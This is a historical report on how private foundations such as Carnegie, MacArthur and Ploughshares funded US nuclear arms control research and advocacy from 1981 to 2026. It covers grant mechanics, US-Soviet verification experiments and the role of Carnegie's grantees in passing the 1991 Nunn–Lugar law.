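# Private foundations and nuclear arms control: how they built the field and what happened when funders left

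## The arms control field and the foundations that pay for it

Arms control means negotiated or reciprocal limits on weapons and the checking of those limits, such as a treaty under which Washington and Moscow cap their warheads and inspect one another. Nonproliferation is the effort to stop more states or groups from getting nuclear weapons, such as the 2015 deal that limited Iran's nuclear programme. Disarmament means reducing nuclear arsenals to zero, as a goal or a process. The treaty banning nuclear weapons outright, which states adopted at the United Nations in July 2017, is an example. People use "arms control" loosely for all three, and for the community that works on them.

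In the United States, a fairly small community outside government studies nuclear weapons, proposes limits on them and presses officials to accept those limits. Since the early 1980s, a handful of private foundations have paid for much of this work, chiefly the Carnegie Corporation of New York, the MacArthur Foundation in Chicago and the Ploughshares Fund in San Francisco. When the sculptor and philanthropist Sally Lilienthal started Ploughshares in 1981, the world had more than 56,000 nuclear weapons. It now has about 12,000, according to Ploughshares' *Forty-five years of building a safer world* (2026). Nobody has established how much of that fall the grants caused. Even with more than 40 interviews, paid for by a Carnegie Corporation grant, *Civil Society and Nuclear Risk Reduction* (Onderco, 2025) describes the evidence for foundations' influence as often fragmentary and thorough evaluations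 as scarce.

### Who receives the grants

Michael Krepon wrote the essay *Time for a Big Philanthropic Bet* when MacArthur announced that it was leaving the field. He divided the arms control community into policy-oriented academics, activists, and "wonkish NGOs", meaning policy organisations that focus on technical detail. Krepon co-founded one of these, the Stimson Center in Washington, and wrote that people like him could not have made a career of the work without foundation money. His account is therefore well informed but not neutral.

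The academics work at places such as Harvard's Project on Managing the Atom and Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, where they also train the next generation of specialists. They are valuable partly because their knowledge is rare. Haynes, a former MacArthur grant officer, pointed out in 2010 that very few private citizens know how to take a warhead apart safely, and that the scientists outside government who do know rely on grants to study the problem.

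Washington policy organisations turn research into proposals that officials can use, and they employ specialists between government jobs. Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American side in negotiating New START, the 2010 treaty limiting US and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, had earlier worked at one such organisation, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. One grant maker told Haynes that 14 of his past grantees held senior responsibility for nuclear policy in the Obama administration. The count does not show that they would have done anything different without the grants.

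Campaigners appeal either to the public or directly to Congress. In 2017 a group of Ploughshares grantees, including Peace Action, the Council for a Livable World and the Union of Concerned Scientists, gathered nearly half a million signatures for a pledge that the United States would never use nuclear weapons first. The Union of Concerned Scientists also does technical research, so Krepon's groups overlap.

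### Why governments and companies rarely pay for criticism

Krepon and Carl Robichaud have each explained why work so important to governments depends on private charity. In an earlier essay on the Arms Control Wonk blog, *The Gift of Giving* (2012), Krepon argued that leaders and bureaucracies are too busy with daily business to act as their own think tanks, so they borrow ideas from outside, or fight them. Robichaud, then a programme officer at the Carnegie Corporation, gave another reason in *A conversation with Carl Robichaud on October 14, 2014* (2014), a set of notes that the grant maker Open Philanthropy compiled while it was looking into nuclear policy. He said governments study nuclear questions from a national point of view and can therefore misjudge how their actions will look to others. Missile defence is the standard example. A rival may think that a country building defences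 to protect itself could use them as a shield for a first strike, and may respond by adding missiles.

A defence ministry that relies on nuclear deterrence, the threat of nuclear retaliation, also has little reason to fund people who think that strategy is mistaken, and a company that builds the weapons has even less. *Premeditated* (2026), a report by the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), the coalition that won the 2017 Nobel Peace Prize, estimates that 25 such companies earned at least $38 billion from nuclear work in 2025. It also found that they paid lobbyists in France and the United States more than $138 million that year, though this included lobbying for their other business.

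Governments and weapons makers also fund think tanks. For *Nuclear Weapons Stakeholders Threaten Independent Analysis*, Egeland and Pelopidas surveyed 45 of the world's top-ranked foreign policy and security think tanks. Every one acknowledged income from nuclear weapons contractors, from governments that rely on nuclear deterrence, or from both. From interviews with analysts and grant managers, they identified three ways this money affects research. Outright censorship is rare, though one analyst described an entire project being cancelled after a major funder stepped in. Self-censorship is common, and most of the analysts they interviewed admitted to it. The effect they consider most important is that funders choose which institutes and questions to support, so no one is paid to make some arguments. A grant manager at a company involved in making nuclear weapon systems said the firm funded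 think tanks for the sake of its brand: "If I wanted substantial, solid analysis, I would go elsewhere."

The two researchers concede that their survey has limits. Most think tanks do not disclose the size of each gift, and for some in the sample the money is a small part of the budget. The scholarly version, *No such thing as a free donation?*, concludes that such funding has "real effects on intellectual freedom", but its evidence is interview testimony, not a comparison of what funded and unfunded analysts wrote. The argument about selection also applies to private foundations. A foundation that wants fewer nuclear weapons chooses its grantees too, and an analyst who favours a larger arsenal would be unlikely to get a grant from Ploughshares. Foundations give the field a source of money with different interests, but they are not disinterested.

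### How a foundation's money works

A private foundation usually begins with a large gift from one person or family. It invests the gift, called the endowment, and makes grants out of the returns. US law requires it to pay out roughly 5 percent of the value of its investments each year, and most foundations stay close to that minimum, according to the commercial grants site Granted AI (2026). For the Ford Foundation, with its $18 billion endowment, 5 percent is about $900 million a year. The MacArthur Foundation had assets of $7 billion and gave about $300 million a year, according to a booklet for its thirtieth anniversary. That is a little over 4 percent, but the reasonable costs of running a grant programme also count towards the minimum.

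The law sets how much a foundation must pay out, and the trustees decide what to fund. In October 2026, for example, Heather Gerken, less than a year into her presidency of the Ford Foundation, announced that it would reorganise its spending around democracy, through seven programmes ranging from democratic governance to global cooperation (Associated Press, *The Ford Foundation, one of the world's largest grantmakers, will throw more*, 2026). Her predecessor had reorganised the foundation around inequality in 2015. Grantees have no vote in such decisions, and a foundation has no customers or electorate to object when it drops a field.

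Ploughshares raises money each year from other donors and passes it on as grants, a practice called regranting. Unlike Carnegie and MacArthur, it therefore depends on donors continuing to give.

Grants come in two main forms, project grants and general operating support. A project grant pays for one defined piece of work. MacArthur's information sheet *Enhancing Nuclear Security* lists several, including $1.8 million in 2013 for a postdoctoral programme, seminars and fellowships at Princeton, and $220,000 the same year for the Fissile Materials Working Group, a coalition of more than 65 organisations concerned with nuclear terrorism. Recipients may spend general operating support on anything within their mission, including rent, salaries and unexpected crises. Project grants let a funder see what its money paid for, but an organisation that depends on them has trouble keeping a specialist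 whose subject is out of fashion, and may have to reshape its work around each new call for proposals. Gerken told the Associated Press that Ford's most resilient grantees had been those with more flexible funding, and Ford now promises more of it, in larger amounts and over several years.

Tax law further constrains foundations in this field. A private foundation pays a penalty tax if it earmarks a grant for lobbying, which roughly means urging legislators or the public to support or oppose particular legislation. Treasury regulations count a treaty that needs the Senate's consent as legislation from the time American negotiators begin talking to the other parties, so urging senators to approve an arms control treaty is lobbying. A foundation may still fund nonpartisan research and public education. It may also give general operating support to a charity that lobbies within its own, looser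 limits, as long as the foundation does not earmark the money for lobbying.

Many foundations restrict themselves more than the law requires. Haynes complained that too few supported public debate over treaties, sometimes because they worried about the lobbying rules, although there were plenty of legal ways to help groups that educate lawmakers. Robichaud, who worked for a foundation that funded research in the field, said in 2014 that Ploughshares funded advocacy but Carnegie and MacArthur did not. He thought the field was strong in research and fairly weak in advocacy.

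### The main funders

Andrew Carnegie, the steel magnate, founded two separate institutions that appear throughout this history. The Carnegie Corporation of New York is a foundation that makes grants. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace is a think tank and, despite its name, receives grants. The MacArthur Foundation's *$21 million to support a stronger more diverse nuclear field* lists the Endowment among the recipients, along with the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington organisation that once made grants itself.

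The start and end dates below cover only nuclear work, since most of these foundations had other programmes. The record is thinner for the funders that left before MacArthur, and their dates come from Onderco and from Robichaud's 2014 account.

| Funder | Years active in the nuclear field | What it mainly paid for |
|---|---|---|
| Carnegie Corporation of New York | 1980s to the present | Policy research, unofficial dialogue with rival states, training of experts |
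| MacArthur Foundation | 1984 to 2023 | Independent research, fellowships, university centres, policy organisations |
| Ploughshares Fund | 1981 to the present | Regranting, including for advocacy on Iran and the nuclear budget |
| Ford Foundation | Active by 1991; withdrew from the 1990s | Research and pilot projects, including some behind the Nunn–Lugar programme |
| W. Alton Jones Foundation | Withdrew from the 1990s | Nuclear security causes |
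| Hewlett Foundation | Had left by October 2014 | Its Nuclear Security Initiative, including research outside the United States |
| Nuclear Threat Initiative | 2001 to the present; had stopped making grants by October 2014 | Mostly its own projects, plus contracts with partner organisations |

MacArthur took years to leave the field. It made the decision at the end of 2020, as it later recounted in *A Year of Critical Work and Tough Calls*, and announced it in February 2021. It made its last nuclear grants in 2022 and expected the projects to finish in 2024, according to its page on the *Nuclear Challenges* programme. MacArthur's *Four Decades in Pursuit of a More Peaceful World* dates the end of the programme to December 2023 and puts the total since 1984 at nearly 2,000 grants and roughly $550 million. The dollar total is approximate. An earlier MacArthur page, also called *Nuclear Challenges*,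 gave more than $443 million for the three decades before the programme began, in categories that included Asian security. Adding the $100 million of 2015–2020 and the closing $30 million brings the sum above $570 million.

MacArthur has since partly returned to the field. In 2026 its president announced a Peace Program with longer-term general operating grants, but the announcement, Palfrey's *Reimagining Peace*, covers peace and security broadly and includes no commitment to nuclear grants. The Carnegie Corporation never left the field, and in January 2026 it awarded $8.2 million to 20 organisations (*$8.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Awarded by Carnegie Corporation*, 2026).

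Foundation grants for nuclear issues are small compared with government spending on nuclear weapons. Robichaud estimated that Carnegie and MacArthur each gave about $10 million a year to nuclear issues in 2014, and Ploughshares $4–5 million, for a total of about $25 million. ICAN estimates that the United States spent $69.2 billion on nuclear weapons in 2025, or about $131,000 a minute. At that rate, the three funders' combined annual giving would cover a little over three hours. ICAN campaigns for abolition and has an interest in a high estimate, but its figure looks moderate next to the Congressional Budget Office's projection of $946 billion over 2025–2034, or nearly $95 billion a year. The gap does not by itself prove that the grants are too small, since they pay for salaries and meetings, which cost less than submarines. But it does explain why funders look for places where a modest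 grant might change how the government spends its much larger nuclear budget.

### Main events, 1981–2026

- **1981:** Sally Lilienthal founds the Ploughshares Fund in San Francisco.
- **1984:** MacArthur sets up its international peace and security programme.
- **1991:** Congress passes the Nunn–Lugar Act, which pays to secure and dismantle former Soviet weapons.
- **1990s:** The Ford and W. Alton Jones foundations begin to withdraw from the field.
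- **1999:** The US Senate refuses to ratify the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty.
- **2001:** Ted Turner and Sam Nunn found the Nuclear Threat Initiative.
- **2010:** The United States and Russia sign New START.
- **2014:** By October, Hewlett has left the field and the Nuclear Threat Initiative no longer makes grants.
- **2015:** Iran and six world powers conclude the Iran nuclear deal; MacArthur begins its Nuclear Challenges programme.
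- **2017:** States adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons at the United Nations.
- **2018:** The United States withdraws from the Iran nuclear deal.
- **2020:** At the end of the year, MacArthur decides to stop its nuclear grants.
- **2021:** MacArthur announces its exit in February and starts a final round of grants.
- **2022:** MacArthur makes its last nuclear grants.
- **2023:** MacArthur's nuclear programme closes in December.
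- **January 2026:** The Carnegie Corporation awards $8.2 million in nuclear grants.
- **February 2026:** New START expires.
- **By July 2026:** MacArthur announces its Peace Program.

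## How grants built a body of experts in the 1980s

At the start of the 1980s, few young Americans were going into nuclear policy. The Vietnam War had put many students off international security altogether, according to *Reflecting on the Origins and Successes of Our Nuclear Grantmaking*, MacArthur's November 2024 interview with Kennette Benedict, who ran its peace and security programme until 2005. Meanwhile, relations with Moscow were getting worse, and President Reagan was talking about adding to the American arsenal.

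Over the next few years the foundations paid for nearly every stage of an expert's career. A fellowship let a graduate student or young physicist study nuclear questions at a university centre, and grants to think tanks meant the same person could find a job afterwards. Other grants paid for meetings with Soviet scientists working on the same problems, and for dinners and seminars where the experts got to know members of Congress. Funders call it field-building when they pay for the people, posts, institutions and meetings that keep work on a subject going.

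### Carnegie's Avoiding Nuclear War programme

David Hamburg, a psychiatrist, became president of the Carnegie Corporation in December 1982. The foundation was then "primarily interested in education" and in some aspects of public affairs, according to Carnegie Corporation's *Annual Report 1982* (1982). Hamburg was already interested in nuclear danger. In 1978 he had helped organise a Pugwash conference on preventing international crises, and he kept up with the Soviet scholars afterwards. Pugwash is a series of meetings that has brought together scientists from rival countries since 1957. In the autumn of 1983 Carnegie's trustees approved four new programmes. Avoiding Nuclear War was listed first, ahead of education for a technological economy, the prevention of harm to children, and developing countries.

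Hamburg explained the choice in his essay for Carnegie Corporation's *Annual Report 1983* (1983). He thought that governments would not give up nuclear weapons in the foreseeable future, and he considered the Soviet regime insecure, aggressive and heavily reliant on force. He also thought deterrence could fail, because a nuclear threat deters only if there is a real possibility of carrying it out, and two rivals who rely on such threats can still stumble into war. Washington and Moscow had backed away from confrontations in Berlin, Cuba and the Middle East, mainly out of fear. But new weapons were cutting warning times to a few minutes, and governments might leave launch decisions to computers or to commanders in the field.

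Hamburg, a psychiatrist, went on to argue that a crisis surprises leaders, threatens what they are responsible for and exhausts them, and that severe stress impairs the complex thinking they need. He therefore put less trust in managing crises than in what he called crisis prevention, meaning rules and procedures that would keep the two governments far from a confrontation. He hoped they could agree on such rules even if they stayed hostile.

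Carnegie's first major grants went to a few of the strongest American universities. Hamburg wanted weapons experts to work continuously with Soviet specialists, ethicists and researchers who understood behaviour under stress. Harvard's project, under Graham Allison, Albert Carnesale and Joseph Nye, led to the 1985 book *Hawks, Doves, and Owls*. Hawks fear that weakness will cause war, and doves fear that provocation will. The editors added owls, who fear that leaders will lose control of events. Hamburg's essay places him among the owls.

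He also proposed "linkage" grants to connect scholars with officials. He argued that scholars would do more useful work if they knew what policymakers faced, and that policymakers would get more options to choose from. A few other grants would support public education about the medical effects of nuclear war, at home and, if possible, in the Soviet Union, and studies of how relations between the two countries might improve over decades.

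Carnegie could afford all this because its investments were doing well. They grew from $380.7 million in September 1982 to $517.3 million a year later, and reached about $807 million by September 1987. For fiscal 1984 Hamburg had about $20 million for grants of every kind, about $7 million more than the year before. In Carnegie Corporation's *Annual Report 1987* (1987) he recalled that more than half of the foundation's efforts were to go to the young, which suggests that the nuclear programme began with less than $10 million a year. By 1987 the nuclear programme's grants filled 18 pages of the annual list, more than any other programme's, though page count is a poor measure of spending. Most of Carnegie's individual grants were modest. In the 1987 programme for developing countries, the main grants ranged from $50,000 to just under $1 million, usually over one to three years, and smaller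 grants of $25,000 or less paid for things like conferences and planning.

### MacArthur's fellowships and the Brookings grants

A year later, in 1984, Jerome Wiesner, a MacArthur board member who had advised Presidents Kennedy and Johnson on science, led the creation of the foundation's peace and security programme. He recruited Ruth Adams from the Pugwash conferences as its first director. According to the MacArthur Foundation, the board and an advisory panel argued through the first year over whether to concentrate on nuclear weapons or include the wider causes of war, and settled on an approach open to many disciplines. Hamburg had wanted "the ablest and best-informed minds", but Wiesner favoured graduate students and postdoctoral fellows because they would ask established scholars what he called "rude questions".

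MacArthur paid for fellowships at major universities and funded scholars elsewhere through the Social Science Research Council, a New York organisation that supports academic research. It also gave research and writing grants to individuals, including journalists, activists and independent analysts. Fellows needed somewhere to work, so MacArthur also supported university centres. Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation was "a tiny little program" when the grants began, Benedict recalled, and grew with the foundation's help.

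Think tanks gave the newly trained specialists an alternative to working in government or leaving the subject. The largest known grant of this kind went to the Brookings Institution in Washington, which received seven grants from MacArthur between December 1984 and December 1989, the last worth $5 million over five years. These figures come from a case study by Scott Kohler, one of many accounts collected by Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy. Soskis's *Nunn-Lugar Report* (2013) examined what foundations had contributed to the 1991 law on Soviet weapons. Brookings used the MacArthur money, support from Carnegie and income from its own endowment to develop the idea of cooperative security, under which rivals open their arsenals to each other's scrutiny and reduce them together. John Steinbruner, who directed foreign policy studies at Brookings, led the work and soon had partners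 at Harvard and Stanford.

The five-year term mattered as much as the sum. A director who could count on $1 million a year until 1994 could hire people and let them work on questions that officials were not yet asking. Benedict (2004), who still ran MacArthur's programme at the time, complained that foundations had since turned to project grants of one to three years, which could hollow out organisations.

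### Working with Soviet scientists

Hamburg's links with Soviet scholars began with the 1978 Pugwash conference. Joint study groups followed, mainly through the two countries' academies of sciences. The Soviet Academy was a state body, but Hamburg considered it the only place where Soviet scholars had some independence from political control. In interviews for Carnegie's oral history, he described joint groups on arms control and crisis prevention that met twice a year, once in each country. Younger scholars travelled back and forth between meetings to prepare the papers. Participants in unofficial talks like these do not speak for their governments, so they can test a proposal without committing anyone to it.

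Two ventures went beyond discussion, and one dealt with nuclear testing. Four countries set off fifty nuclear explosions in 1981, according to Ploughshares. A treaty banning all tests would be worth little unless each side could catch the other cheating, and the Reagan administration maintained that it could not reliably detect Soviet violations. Seismometers thousands of kilometres away can record a large underground explosion, but earthquakes and background noise may hide a small one. Instruments near the Soviet test site would pick up more, but American seismologists had none there.

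Mikhail Gorbachev suspended Soviet nuclear tests in August 1985. In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group known for suing polluters, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences that each side's scientists would set up seismic stations around the other's main test site. By July American seismologists were recording near the Semipalatinsk site in Kazakhstan, although their own government had no such arrangement with Moscow. The Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987, after which the Americans had to switch off their instruments during Soviet tests.

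The stations never measured a Soviet nuclear explosion at close range, but they showed that seismic waves travelled well through the region's rock, which made small explosions easier to detect. They also showed that Soviet authorities would admit foreign monitors to a military area. This was as much a political result as a scientific one, because American officials had long doubted that Moscow would accept inspection on its own soil.

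In July 1989, NRDC scientists took a radiation detector aboard a Soviet cruiser in the Black Sea to test whether inspectors could tell which cruise missiles at sea carried nuclear warheads. The detector picked up the warhead on one missile at close range, though the radiation would have been weaker from farther away. MacArthur helped pay for the trip, which its own history dates to 1987. John Holdren, then on the foundation's board and later President Obama's science adviser, said he did not think anyone else would have funded it. He may be right about that trip, but Jane Wales, a former Carnegie programme officer whose history of the period Soskis excerpts, wrote that Carnegie, MacArthur and the W. Alton Jones Foundation all supported NRDC's verification experiments.

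The same three foundations paid for the other venture, a group of American and Soviet scientists that worked out options for arms control and disarmament. Wales described it as a "brain trust" to Gorbachev. Pugwash had brought scientists from the two countries together for almost thirty years, and the academies' joint groups were already meeting when Gorbachev took office, so Kohler's claim that this was the first approved collaboration between their nuclear scientists is hard to accept. The difference was that the Soviet leader now wanted the advice. Evgeny Velikhov, a nuclear physicist who had worked with Hamburg on arms control since 1980, was close enough to Gorbachev to introduce Hamburg to him.

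Nobody quoted in Soskis's survey names a Soviet decision that came out of the group. Hamburg thought the years of meetings had fed ideas to Gorbachev, but he was describing a project he had led and financed. The meetings more clearly built working relationships, and by 1991 a number of American specialists knew their Soviet counterparts personally.

### Introducing experts to legislators

The linkage grants that Hamburg had proposed in 1983 came to fund regular dinners, seminars and retreats. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, Carnegie and W. Alton Jones paid for a Washington dinner series on long-term "Security Options", where their grantees met officials from Congress and the executive branch. MacArthur and Carnegie supported seminars run by former senator Dick Clark at the Aspen Institute, where legislators and scholars spent a week on a subject such as relations with Moscow or South Africa's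 move away from apartheid. Current, former and likely future senior officials could spend a week each year with the Aspen Strategy Group.

Legislators spent a week on one subject at Carnegie's meetings, and those who mostly dealt with domestic matters left knowing which experts to call. Ashton Carter, who led a research team at Harvard, and William Perry, who led one at Stanford, wrote that they had often met Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar at these meetings. When Carter's team finished its 1991 study of the Soviet arsenal, he took it to people he already knew.

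Nunn and Hamburg also met the Soviet side together. After a meeting with Gorbachev in 1988, Hamburg told him that the Cold War could be over by the turn of the century, then asked Nunn whether he had got carried away. Nunn thought Hamburg was right about the direction but perhaps a little optimistic about the date. The Soviet Union collapsed three years later. The best-connected people in the network had not foreseen this, but because of the grants they already knew one another when it happened.

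### Ploughshares and the nuclear freeze

These arrangements mostly left out the public. Millions of Americans became alarmed about nuclear war in the early 1980s, and many joined the campaign for a nuclear freeze. Randall Forsberg, a defence researcher, had proposed in 1980 that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. In June 1982, up to a million people marched in New York, by the organisers' estimate. Voters in several states approved freeze resolutions that autumn, and the House of Representatives passed one in May 1983.

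The same alarm led to the Ploughshares Fund. In 1981 Sally Lilienthal invited Lew Butler, a San Francisco civic leader, and Owen Chamberlain, a Nobel Prize-winning physicist, to her living room to discuss how they might change the world. Chamberlain said that no other problem compared to nuclear weapons. Butler recalled that after a silence the group agreed, and the foundation began there.

Ploughshares was legally a public charity rather than a private foundation, so it had more freedom to lobby than Carnegie or MacArthur. This mattered for the nuclear freeze, whose supporters sought ballot measures and congressional resolutions, both of which count as legislation. Ploughshares could support such campaigns but had no fortune to draw on, so its grants were small. Its own history is not always reliable on the early years. The fund says that it was there for "the first test-ban treaties", but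 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the first in 1963, eighteen years before Ploughshares was founded.

Carnegie plainly preferred experts to the mass movement. In his essay, Hamburg wrote of scholars, scientists and policymakers, and presented the public as an audience to inform. The evidence that MacArthur shared this preference is weaker. George Lopez, a peace researcher and later a grantee, said that its individual grants went to "a whole panorama of activists", including people who had created and led the freeze. Forsberg herself won one of MacArthur's no-strings fellowships in 1983. Michael Krepon, writing on the Arms Control Wonk blog, also listed the freeze among the campaigns that philanthropy had nurtured, although he did not name the funders.

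The timing is also evidence against the idea that foundation money pushed the campaigners aside. The freeze was already a national movement, and at its strongest, in 1982 and early 1983, before either foundation had a nuclear programme. Carnegie's trustees approved theirs in the autumn of 1983, and MacArthur set up its own in 1984. The foundations then put most of their money into people who could keep working after the mass protests ended. This choice had a drawback, as twenty years later Benedict was still looking for ways to get policy analysis to a broader public. In the 2024 interview she spoke of a "democratic deficit" on nuclear danger and said that progress had come when more people were engaged, as in the test-ban campaigns of the 1950s and the freeze.

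Scholars disagree about whether mass protest or the work of experts did more to advance arms control. Lawrence Wittner, who wrote a three-volume history of the movement against nuclear weapons, credits protest with pushing reluctant governments, including Reagan's, to act. In *Unarmed Forces*, the political scientist Matthew Evangelista traces Soviet restraint to scientists and other private citizens who worked across the Cold War divide, which gives much more weight to the kind of people foundations funded. Both explanations can be true because they concern different governments. American politicians had to answer to voters who supported a freeze, while Soviet officials had no such voters and listened to physicists. But foundations had a practical reason to prefer the scientists, since a grant could pay for a seismic station but could not easily bring more people to protests.

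### What existed before the grants

The evidence suggests that Carnegie and MacArthur revitalised arms control and nonproliferation research, a smaller role than Soskis gives them in writing that they "seeded the field." Hamburg acknowledged in 1983 that "many people" were already working on how to cap the arms race and stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Carnegie's later account of his programme describes its purpose as revitalising the study of international security, which had already had one generation of scholars.

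That generation worked in the 1950s and 1960s. Carl Robichaud told Open Philanthropy in 2014 that deterrence theory came out of universities and think tanks. Krepon dates the theory of arms control to the beginning of the Kennedy administration, when academics did most of the work. Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin published its best-known statement, *Strategy and Arms Control*, in 1961. Private grants in that period also helped pay for the Pugwash meetings and for campaigns against atmospheric nuclear tests.

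In 2004 Benedict wrote that the Ford Foundation and MacArthur had done the most to bring new scholars into peace and security "over the past thirty years", a period that begins about a decade before MacArthur's programme. In 1973 a Ford grant helped the biochemist Paul Doty start the Harvard programme that became the Belfer Center. Benedict later said that MacArthur gave the Belfer Center "some of the first funding" in 1984, but by then it had been training fellows for about ten years. When MacArthur and Carnegie began funding the field, Harvard already had staff, a reputation and a journal, *International Security*. Grants from the two foundations allowed Harvard's centre and a few similar ones to grow, and paid for the Soviet meetings and contacts with Congress that universities had less reason to finance.

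How much difference this made is hard to measure. Many of Soskis's sources mentioned the long-term effect of more than a decade of grants, but he found none detailed enough to give "a clear picture of how philanthropy shaped these fields". He relied mainly on Carnegie's own publications, scholarly work and participants' recollections, and had looked at only a few of the annual reports. He still wanted to know how much Carnegie and MacArthur had spent in the 1980s and 1990s, and how that compared with researchers' funding from other sources.

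The missing comparison matters because professors at Harvard or Stanford draw a salary whether or not a foundation funds their research. Soskis could not establish whether scholars such as Carter would have done similar work with their universities' support alone. The case that grants made a difference is stronger for work that no university would routinely have paid for, such as sending seismologists to Kazakhstan or senators to a week of seminars. This work also mattered most in the autumn of 1991, when the Soviet Union was breaking up and Congress had a few weeks left before its recess.

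## How Carnegie's grantees helped produce the Nunn–Lugar programme

In August 1991 senior Soviet officials put Mikhail Gorbachev under house arrest and tried to seize power. The coup collapsed after three days, but the central government never recovered its authority, and the republics began to leave the union. Several of them had Soviet nuclear weapons on their territory. Carter, in *Reducing the Nuclear Dangers from the Former Soviet Union*, put the total at more than 27,000 weapons. Senators who debated the problem that November used figures between 27,000 and 30,000, and the Belfer Center's *What Happened to the Soviet Superpower's Nuclear Arsenal?*, written twenty years later, gives 35,000. According to the Carnegie Corporation, Ukraine had the world's third-largest arsenal, Kazakhstan the fourth and Belarus the eighth.

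Specialists feared that the new governments would fight over who inherited the weapons, and that whoever inherited them would lose track of some. Blair (1992) described how "renegades" might seize, steal or buy a weapon and offer it on an international black market. He thought the danger was especially acute because the army was moving large numbers of tactical weapons, which are smaller and meant for the battlefield. Thousands of weapons scientists were also about to lose their salaries, and other governments might hire them.

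Until then, as Carter pointed out, Moscow had kept control of its nuclear weapons without a major incident since its first test in 1949, even through a coup. The Carnegie Corporation later described the same control system less favourably than its grantee had, as "weak to begin with, and riddled with problems". Carter's worry, he told senators, was that the guards, officers and procedures that keep nuclear weapons safe can't be isolated from the troubles of the society around them.

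### Cooperative security and *Soviet Nuclear Fission*

By the autumn of 1991, the United States had more to fear from Soviet weakness than from Soviet strength. Ordinary arms control did not suit this problem. A treaty that caps missiles assumes two governments that mistrust each other but firmly control their own weapons, and a limit on numbers would not keep a warhead from being stolen.

Cooperative security, the idea that Steinbruner's group at Brookings had been developing, treats some dangers as common to both sides, so that each has reason to help the other keep its weapons secure. Brookings worked with Harvard, Stanford, the Carnegie Endowment and, on the Soviet side, Moscow's Institute for the Study of the USA and Canada. William Perry's team at Stanford studied the huge Soviet arms industry and how its factories might turn to civilian production, while Ashton Carter's team at Harvard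 studied the nuclear arsenal. Carter, Perry and Steinbruner did not publish their joint statement, *A New Concept of Cooperative Security*, until 1992, after Congress had acted. The Senate had received the narrower Harvard study instead.

*Soviet Nuclear Fission* (Carter, Miller and colleagues, 1991) identified three dangers in the Soviet breakup. New states might end up with weapons in an arrangement that was neither safe nor stable. Someone might seize, steal, sell or use a weapon or its parts. Weapons, parts or expertise might also leave Soviet territory and help other countries build bombs. The study recommended that the American government pay to help the successor states secure what they had inherited. Carter later recalled, "We had the study but not yet the audience of people in power".

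Accounts differ over who paid for the study. The Carnegie Corporation traces it to its Prevention of Proliferation Task Force, which it financed through grants to Brookings. A case study from the National Defense University, a Pentagon college, names Carnegie alone, while Soskis credits both Carnegie and MacArthur. Carl Robichaud, then at Carnegie, told Open Philanthropy that the whole Nunn–Lugar programme grew largely out of research and pilot projects that MacArthur, Carnegie and Ford funded. Carnegie's part is the best documented, partly because Carnegie has published the most about it.

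David Hamburg said in his oral history that the steering committee for Carnegie's work on preventing proliferation had five members: himself, Perry, Steinbruner and Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. If the two senators had joined by the autumn of 1991, as his account implies, the people Carter needed to persuade were already helping to oversee the project.

### November 1991

Shortly after the coup, Nunn, a Georgia Democrat who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, was at an Aspen Institute conference in Budapest when another participant invited him to Moscow to meet Gorbachev. He came home convinced that the United States had to help keep Soviet weapons under central control. Les Aspin, his House counterpart, had meanwhile proposed $1 billion in humanitarian aid. Nunn and Aspin merged the two ideas and tried to attach them to the annual defence bill while House and Senate negotiators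 were settling its final text.

Nunn and Aspin made their proposal when Americans were worried about the economy and Democrats had been attacking President Bush for caring more about foreigners than about people at home. The White House gave the proposal little support, and opponents called it foreign aid paid for out of the defence budget. Nunn and Aspin withdrew it on 13 November.

Six days later, on Tuesday 19 November, Hamburg brought Carter, Perry and Steinbruner to meet Nunn and Lugar, an Indiana Republican. Carter summarised the Harvard findings. The senators' aides turned out to be working on a similar scheme, and after the meeting Carter stayed behind with three of them, Robert Bell, Ken Myers and Richard Combs, to draft a bill. Participants disagree about whose office they met in. Carter and Perry's memoir places the meeting in Nunn's office but, a few lines later, the drafting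 in Lugar's. Nunn, Lugar and Combs all remembered Lugar's office. The location made no difference to the substance, but the disagreement shows that recollections written years later can be unreliable on small facts.

On Thursday 21 November Nunn and Lugar hosted a working breakfast for 16 senators from both parties, and Carter repeated his briefing. Nunn swore him to secrecy about the bargaining that followed. Carter and Perry wrote that some of the senators who offered support were thinking of more than loose weapons. The group settled on $500 million for destroying weapons and $200 million for humanitarian aid. The next day the two senators made their case in a *Washington Post* column, and by Saturday the Senate had agreed to consider the weapons funding on Monday. The Senate had already passed the annual defence bill, so Nunn and Lugar attached their amendment to a minor bill about transferring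 tanks and artillery to NATO allies.

The Congressional Record's *Senate Debate on the Conventional Forces in Europe Treaty Implementation Act* (1991) contains the senators' remarks before the vote. Ted Stevens of Alaska described Soviet scientists who had come to Washington and made "a very, very compelling case" for technical and financial help. David Boren, who chaired the Intelligence Committee, cited warnings from American intelligence. Nunn presented the Harvard study's conclusions and asked his colleagues to imagine Yugoslavia, then sliding into war, with thousands of nuclear weapons.

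Robert Byrd of West Virginia mattered more than most because he chaired the committee that controlled spending. He had voted against foreign aid for years and wanted his constituents to understand that this was not foreign aid "in the usual sense". Nunn's draft would have earmarked defence funds directly, but Byrd insisted on rewording it so that the money would still need an appropriation. He then added a request that negotiators on an emergency spending bill, one of the last that session, provide the money. Nunn believed that the White House did not object, but he had no statement of support from it.

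The Senate approved the amendment by 86 votes to 8. Carter and Perry date the vote to 28 November, but the Senate's list of votes puts it on 25 November, and the 28th was Thanksgiving. The House agreed by voice vote soon afterwards. The Senate had set a ceiling of $500 million, which several later accounts give as the final figure, but the law authorised $400 million. Bush signed it on 12 December, and Gorbachev resigned thirteen days later.

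### What changed between the two bills

The Senate's quick reversal is the usual evidence that foundation money made the difference. As Soskis explains, one bill on Soviet weapons failed, a similar one passed within weeks, and in between senators heard a briefing that Carnegie had helped to finance. He compares the failed bill to the control in an experiment. Nunn and Lugar called it the most abrupt change in Senate opinion they had seen.

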